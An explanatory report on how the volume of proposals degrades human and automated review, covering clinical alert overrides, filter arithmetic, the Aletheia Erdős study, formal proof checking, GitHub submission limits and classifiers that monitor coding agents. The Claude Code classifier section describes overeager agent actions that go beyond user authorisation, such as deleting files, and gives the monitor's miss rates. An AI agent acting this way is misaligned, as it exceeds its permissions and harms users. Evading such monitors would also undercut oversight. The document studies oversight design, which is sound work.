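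Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies in which pharmacists or other experts judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
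| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are too wide to support a single conclusion about doctors. Nearly every override was sensible in some hospitals, because the alerts were mostly irrelevant, while doctors in others dismissed many warnings that they should have heeded. A high override rate can therefore reflect either good or poor judgement, and so can the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

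A doctor who overrides an alert has not necessarily ignored it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some may have picked the first plausible reason on the list, but others probably followed the alert's advice while keeping the prescription.

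*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

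None of these figures shows habituation directly, because that would require following the same doctors as they saw more alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports the nearest evidence, a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The doctors may have grown used to the alerts, but the software may also have produced more irrelevant ones.

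Doctors may also override alerts because they have learned that most are irrelevant, rather than because they have stopped paying attention to them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing how an alert looks without changing how often it is right. Doctors who had stopped paying attention should then respond more often, while those who had learned that the alerts were unreliable should soon go back to overriding them.

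According to the drug-allergy review, fatigue with one type of alert may also reduce responses to other types. In a coding tool, hundreds of prompts about reading files might make a user less attentive to a prompt about deleting them. This risk is a stronger reason to remove trivial prompts than the time they take.

### What is known about AI review itself

The experiments on AI review discussed so far do not settle whether reviewers get less accurate within a session. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found happened over as long as seven months, not within a single day. Beck and colleagues' participants each checked only ten tables, which took about nine minutes, and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had six cases each.

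An organisation could test whether judgement worsens by placing seeded items at random positions in the queue and comparing hit rates in the first and last hours of the day. It would need a total of about 120 good seeds for each of the two hours to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 84% to 69%. If each reviewer checked three good seeds in each hour every day, one reviewer would take 40 working days to supply the data, and eight reviewers would take a week. At six minutes per check, the good seeds alone would take up almost a third of those two hours.

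The team should also vary when people start work. If everyone starts at nine, the team can't separate the effect of reviewing for six hours from the effect of it being three in the afternoon. Staggered shifts would allow the comparison that Andersson and colleagues made, with the advantage that the seeded proposals have known right answers.

### Breaks, shorter sessions, rotation and varied prompts

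Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They want companies that deploy agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise the signs of fatigue and preserve their expertise in the work itself. They also want developers to add pauses and other obstacles at important moments. This is a position paper and has no data on the effects of these measures. Much of it also concerns skills that fade over months of relying on AI, which a short rest would not restore.

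Breaks have the most evidence, but the findings conflict. The rate of favourable parole rulings returned to its original level after a snack or lunch. However, judges chose when to stop, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether food, rest or a better mood caused the change. The Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after a break.

Two 15-minute breaks would reduce the day's careful checks from 60 to 55. The reviewer would then need an average hit rate about 9% higher, for example 84% instead of 77%, to find as many good proposals as before. That is plausible if the decline over a session is as large as in the parole data, and unlikely if it is as small as the decline among the nurses. Reviewers also have good reasons to rest that are unrelated to accuracy, as Andersson and colleagues acknowledge.

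The case for shorter sessions depends on the kind of review. Mackworth's finding suggests that half an hour may be too long for someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past. For careful reading, the field studies conflict. The parole judges took their first break after about eight cases, or less than 50 minutes of hearings, and had become much harsher by then. The nurses showed no clear change after 6.5 hours, which included their ordinary breaks. A team that splits the day into short sessions is therefore guessing that this helps, but it loses little if the reviewers have other work to do in between.

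Whether rotating reviewers between tasks would help depends on why their attention fails. Moving from permission prompts to code changes should revive reviewers who are bored, but those who are overloaded need rest rather than another demanding task. A team could compare the two remedies by giving some reviewers a different task for half an hour and others half an hour off. Handing work from one reviewer to another suits short, self-contained proposals better than long ones, because someone who takes over a half-read code change has to learn the program before judging it.

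Varying the appearance of prompts should help only if people have stopped noticing them. It would do little for a doctor who reads every alert and overrides most because they are irrelevant. Random changes of colour or layout may also become familiar, and they make routine prompts slower to answer. The word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect on Skitka's students, perhaps because it appeared whether or not the instruction was right. A change of appearance is more informative if it is reserved for commands that could do lasting damage, such as deleting a folder or sending data to an outside address. To test this, researchers could plant dangerous commands, show half in the new design and half in the old, and measure whether users refuse more of those in the new design and whether the difference lasts beyond the first week.

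## Choosing which proposals reach a person

A filter shortens the queue by removing some proposals before the main reviewer sees them, whereas breaks and rotation leave all 300 in place. The filter can be a program, an AI model or a person who makes a quick check. Like the reviewer, it lets some bad proposals through and discards some good ones.

Suppose a filter passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. It then passes 81 of the day's 300 proposals, 27 good and 54 bad. A third of these are good, compared with a tenth before filtering, and the reviewer has about 267 seconds for each instead of 72. But the filter also rejects three good proposals a day without anyone seeing them.

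If h is the share of good proposals that the filter passes and f is the share of bad ones, the base rate changes from p to

p′ = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

The same rule is simpler when stated in odds. The filter multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by h/f, which is 4.5 here, so odds of one to nine become one to two. If a filter passes equal shares of good and bad proposals, h/f is one, and the filter does no better than picking proposals at random.

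A higher base rate also lowers the best decision threshold. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who treats both errors as equally bad, would approve 20 good proposals and five bad ones a day after this filter, compared with 14 and five without it. This assumes that the remaining bad proposals are as easy to recognise as before, which is optimistic because a filter tends to remove the obvious ones. If d′ fell to 1.5, the reviewer would approve 17 good proposals and six bad ones. The reviewer might also read less carefully, assuming the filter has already checked the proposals.

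### How strict the filter should be

At six minutes per check, the reviewer can examine only 60 of the 81 proposals. The next table compares this filter with two stricter versions. All three separate good proposals from bad equally well (a d′ of about 2.1) and differ only in their thresholds.

| Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Proposals reaching the reviewer | Share that are good | Good proposals checked in six hours |
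|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 300 | 10% | 6 |
| 90% | 20% | 81 | 33% | 20 |
| 80% | 10% | 51 | 47% | 24 |
| 60% | 3% | 26 | 69% | 18 |

The most lenient filter discards only three good proposals, but another seven go unread because the reviewer runs out of time. The middle one discards six, and the reviewer gets to all the others. The strictest discards 12 and leaves the reviewer idle for more than half the day. A filter should therefore pass roughly as many proposals as the reviewer has time to check, and a team that hires a second reviewer should loosen its filter.

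The gain is smaller if the reviewer also does the follow-up work. If each good proposal needs 24 minutes of follow-up, the middle filter raises the number completed from about four a day to ten. A reviewer who only checked proposals could check four times as many good ones with the same filter.

A filter that takes the reviewer's time has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. A 30-second look at all 300 proposals takes two and a half hours and leaves time for 35 careful checks. If the quick look passes 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, the reviewer finds about 16 good proposals in those 35 checks. If it passes 60% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, the reviewer finds about six, the same number as by skipping the quick look and carefully checking 60 proposals at random.

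### Losses over several stages

Organisations often use more than one filter. A good proposal has to survive all of them, so if the filters make their mistakes independently, the share that gets through is the product of the separate shares:

h = h₁ × h₂ × h₃.

Three filters that each pass 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones would have this effect on the day's 300.

| Filters | Good proposals left | Bad proposals left | Share that are good | Reviewer's time for each |
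|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 270 | 10% | 72 seconds |
| One | 27 | 54 | 33% | 4.4 minutes |
| Two | 24.3 | 10.8 | 69% | 10 minutes |
| Three | 21.9 | 2.2 | 91% | 15 minutes |

Three filters together remove more than a quarter of the good proposals, although each filter looks accurate on its own. If the reviewer then approves 84% of the good ones that remain, the whole process approves 61% of the good ones submitted. To keep 90% of good proposals through three filters, each filter would have to pass about 96.5% of those it receives. The third filter is also not worth the good proposals it removes here, because two filters already leave the reviewer with more than six minutes per proposal.

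Real filters rarely make independent mistakes. Two language models may accept the same faulty proof and reject the same unusual but correct one. The second filter then removes fewer bad proposals, and fewer good ones, than the table suggests. A team can't tell how many good proposals the filters discard by looking only at those that get through, so it needs to audit a sample of what each filter discards.

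### Google DeepMind's Erdős study

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind used three stages of this kind on mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed there as open. The team could not have judged answers to all of them, so Aletheia included an AI verifier that read the attempted proofs in ordinary language. The verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

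Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then graded those answers quickly. The team accepted less reliable verdicts at this stage to save the specialists' time. This left 27 candidates, which the specialists examined closely. They asked outside experts when a correct answer might not be new.

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the problem was open-ended. The results for the other 200 are below.

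| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct as Erdős intended (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

Fifty answers were therefore valid proofs based on a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant, and that reading often made the problem trivial. Someone who checked only the logic would have approved all 63, and four in five of those approvals would have been worthless. The base rate of good answers is almost five times higher if "good" means logically valid than if the answer must also address the intended problem.

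The AI verifier removed 70% of the problems, and about 6% of the answers it passed were correct as intended. The quick graders removed 87% of those answers, which raised the correct share to nearly half (13 of 27). The hit rate of the whole process is unknown because the mathematicians graded only the 212 answers that the verifier passed. Correct solutions may remain among the other 488 problems, and the quick graders may also have discarded some among the 185 answers that never reached the specialists.

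The specialists spent the most time checking whether a solution already existed in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Some problem statements contained copying errors or omissions, either on the website or in Erdős's papers. More often, the agent had confused two legitimate meanings of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Supplying them at the start would have taken less work than having experts find the error later.

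In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem whose statement the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper.

Only five of the 13 solutions appeared to be new, and three of those solved just part of a problem. Of the other eight, Aletheia had found five in existing publications and had come up with three that other people had already found. Feng and colleagues had counted nine solutions as new before they searched the literature a final time and consulted outside experts. They judged that none of the five new results would merit a research paper on its own.

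### What proof checkers leave for people

These figures describe the AI of December 2025. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), AI systems had solved Erdős problems that were famous in their fields by August 2026, including the unit distance conjecture. The reviewer's work has also changed, because AI systems now often write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step.

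Adamczewski and Bloom built a test from 68 conjectures stated in Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one, and a program accepts the answer only if it proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms. They ran five AI systems on the test, for a total of 340 attempts, and nobody had to read a proof to know whether it was valid. In the filter formula, f is zero for invalid proofs, so p′ is 100% however many bad attempts the systems produce.

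People still have to check the statements. For 50 of the conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom took the Lean version from a public library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem. This work grows with the number of problems, not the number of attempts, and people can do it before any AI system starts.

The First Proof project, which had no formal checker, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions written in ordinary mathematical language, with two or three referees for each. Its organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new AI system. But the referees also judged novelty, clarity and citations, and could ask for revisions, none of which Lean can do.

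A formal checker also rejects some good mathematics. An AI system may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that are not yet in Lean's library. Feng and colleagues gave this as one reason for working in ordinary language.

Formal checking also doesn't establish that a formal statement matches the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth was solved depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remained open because the agent had settled only some of their parts or a variant. A mathematician who reviews such proofs still has to determine whether the theorem is the right one and whether it is new, the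 same questions that took longest to answer in the December study.

### Two filters for an agent's commands

When most proposals are good, as with an agent's permission requests, a filter approves the harmless ones automatically and stops or escalates the rest.

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks riskier actions in place of the user. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions.

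| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting something the agent thought was in the way. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it was bound to reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses. It released about 95% of the flagged actions that were harmless and about 11% of those that were overeager.

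The first row comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but the second comes from only 52 overeager actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine of those 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, that these error rates apply, and that a person reviews whatever the classifier stops. With the first stage alone, the person would see about 93 requests, one in ten of them dangerous. Adding the second stage would cut the list to 12, two thirds of them dangerous, but one more dangerous request would run unseen. If the person caught every dangerous request on the short list, they would have to catch at least 89% of those on the long list to do as well. Lengthening the list is therefore a mistake if it makes the person much less careful.

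### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) simulates this trade-off using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, with a deliberately high share of hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An AI model, helped by simple rules for the clear cases, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. Turan assigned these costs to the possible outcomes.

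| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs automatically | Cost if it goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The table assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. On that assumption, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost every proposal to the reviewer, because running one action that should be blocked carries the same penalty as 50 false alarms. If that penalty were smaller, the software could have decided more cases alone.

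Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. After ℓ reviews, this reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity (C) of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at 20% after that. Both actions that need approval and actions that should be blocked count as dangerous.

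| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating about 80 lets through 42%. The software misses some dangerous actions when it escalates fewer, but the reviewer is less tired when the others arrive. If it escalates too few, the software's misses outweigh this benefit.

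Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. The curve is also steep. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 goes from perfect to 20% reliable within 40 reviews, whereas the Swedish nurses' ratings had hardly changed after about 26 calls. A real reviewer would also make mistakes when fresh. Turan acknowledges these limits and credits earlier researchers with the idea of a reviewer who tires as the system escalates more.

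The labels are uncertain too. Turan chose them alone, then compared the judgements of three "reviewers" played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly rule-following. Their agreement was moderate (a multi-rater kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan concludes that no single answer to whether an action is too risky is correct. That may be true, but a model told to play characters with different attitudes to risk will give different answers, and these reveal little about how much human reviewers would disagree.

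The result also depends on the order of the queue. Escalating more actions does harm in this model because safe ones use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer saw the highest risk scores first, the extra actions would come at the end, and even a reviewer at 20% reliability would catch some dangerous ones that would otherwise have run automatically. Escalating everything would then never be worse than escalating less in Turan's model. A team can sort a day's bug reports by risk, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer before it can produce its next request.

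The case for escalating less does not depend on fatigue, because a longer queue also leaves the reviewer less time for each proposal.

### Limits on submissions

A project can also restrict submissions. In February 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has authorised to work on it, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reports that critics said these settings effectively shut out first-time contributors.

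In June GitHub added a milder option, which lets maintainers cap how many pull requests each user without write access (permission to change the code directly) can have open at once. A user who reaches the cap can't open another request until one is merged or closed. Since August an organisation can apply one cap to all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

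*How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) announced plans to exempt contributors automatically based on their merged work, account age or membership of an organisation. The exemptions for merged work and account age arrived on 28 October, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). Maintainers can also exempt people by name, and draft pull requests do not count towards the limit.

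A per-person cap works best when a few people each submit a lot. DataFusion, a data-processing project, introduced one after some contributors sent more than ten pull requests in a day (Lamb, 2026, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*).

The 1,786 slop requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 people, most of whom had opened only one. Even a cap of one open request per person could have blocked or delayed at most 712 of the requests, or 40%. The real figure would have been lower, because some people spread their requests over several projects, and closing a request frees the submitter to open another. Maintainers often reject slop within hours, and the faster they do so, the less the cap slows further submissions.

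Caps and closures apply regardless of what a proposal contains. Automatic tests check the code itself, and could catch several of the problems that led maintainers to reject slop. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers cited a failed build for 42 requests and missing evidence of testing for 67. Bots rejected another 79 for breaking contribution rules, for example by leaving out parts of the required description. Curl goes furthest, requiring a pull request to pass about 200 automatic checks before anyone spends time on it. Such tests cannot detect a working change that nobody wants, and maintainers in the sample rejected 92 requests as pointless.

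### Checking reports before maintainers see them

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot in which people filtered AI-generated vulnerability reports before sending them to maintainers. The reviewers reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

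*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix, which took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in official releases.

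A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, 99 reports would take between 50 and 99 hours, spread over six projects. Reading 2,000 unfiltered findings would take at least 1,000 hours. The pilot moved much of the checking from maintainers to paid specialists. The proposed fixes also saved some of the follow-up work that had overloaded curl.

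Of the 99 reports, 55 had led to fixes within a short time, which suggests that the filter's precision was high. The figures do not show how many of the discarded findings were real vulnerabilities, and a missed one could do serious harm. The organisers also had a commercial interest, since Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. Few projects can expect seven researchers to check their reports, and the six projects in the pilot already received support from a GitHub fund.

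### Filtering by sender

A maintainer can judge who sent a proposal in seconds, which makes the sender's history a tempting filter. Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion and two other data projects, used to give newcomers priority because the projects needed more code and because teaching them was an investment in the community. Now AI produces code far faster than maintainers can review it, and long-standing contributors were waiting weeks for an answer. In October 2026 Lamb decided to give priority to pull requests that:

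- come from people who use the software;
- come from previous contributors;
- already have another contributor's approval;
- come from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere.

One objection is that this excludes able newcomers. Lamb admits that people need a record to get a review and can't build one without being reviewed, but trusts that motivated contributors will find a way. Formally, Lamb only reorders the queue, but when the queue is overloaded, the proposals at the back are in effect rejected.

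Some projects reject requests because of who sent them. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason for 82 rejections. A bot also flagged people for having a new account or copying an unusual number of projects in one day. Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may be mistaking inexperienced people's work for AI slop.

Suppose that, in the running example, 60 of the 300 proposals come from known contributors and 18 of those are good, while 240 come from newcomers and 12 of those are good. A reviewer who checks only the known contributors' proposals uses the whole day and finds 18 good ones, three times as many as in a random 60. With a content filter that passes 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, the reviewer would find 24. Filtering by sender also excludes the same people every day, so they get no chance to improve their record.

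A project that never admits newcomers will eventually run short of reviewers. Reserving some review time for newcomers will usually mean missing few good proposals, provided a content filter screens their proposals first. In this example, which uses invented numbers, giving newcomers ten of the day's 60 checks, chosen at random, reduces the expected number of good proposals found from 18 to 15.5. If the 90%/20% filter screens the newcomers' proposals first, the reviewer finds about 17. A newcomer with a good proposal then has about a 16% chance of a careful review each time, instead of none.

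Reviewers also can't rely on a sender's good record to rule out the rarest and most harmful proposals. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. Chiang's example is the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which came from a developer the project already trusted. Sender history may be a reasonable way to decide whose proposal to read first, but it doesn't justify approving a known contributor's proposal without reading it.

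Chiang proposes that outsiders do part of the review by writing tests, reproducing bugs and checking other people's changes, and that projects recognise this work as a contribution. Newcomers could then build a track record without adding another pull request to the queue. This would help only if maintainers could trust the newcomers' reviews without repeating them, but newcomers can generate reviews with AI as easily as code.
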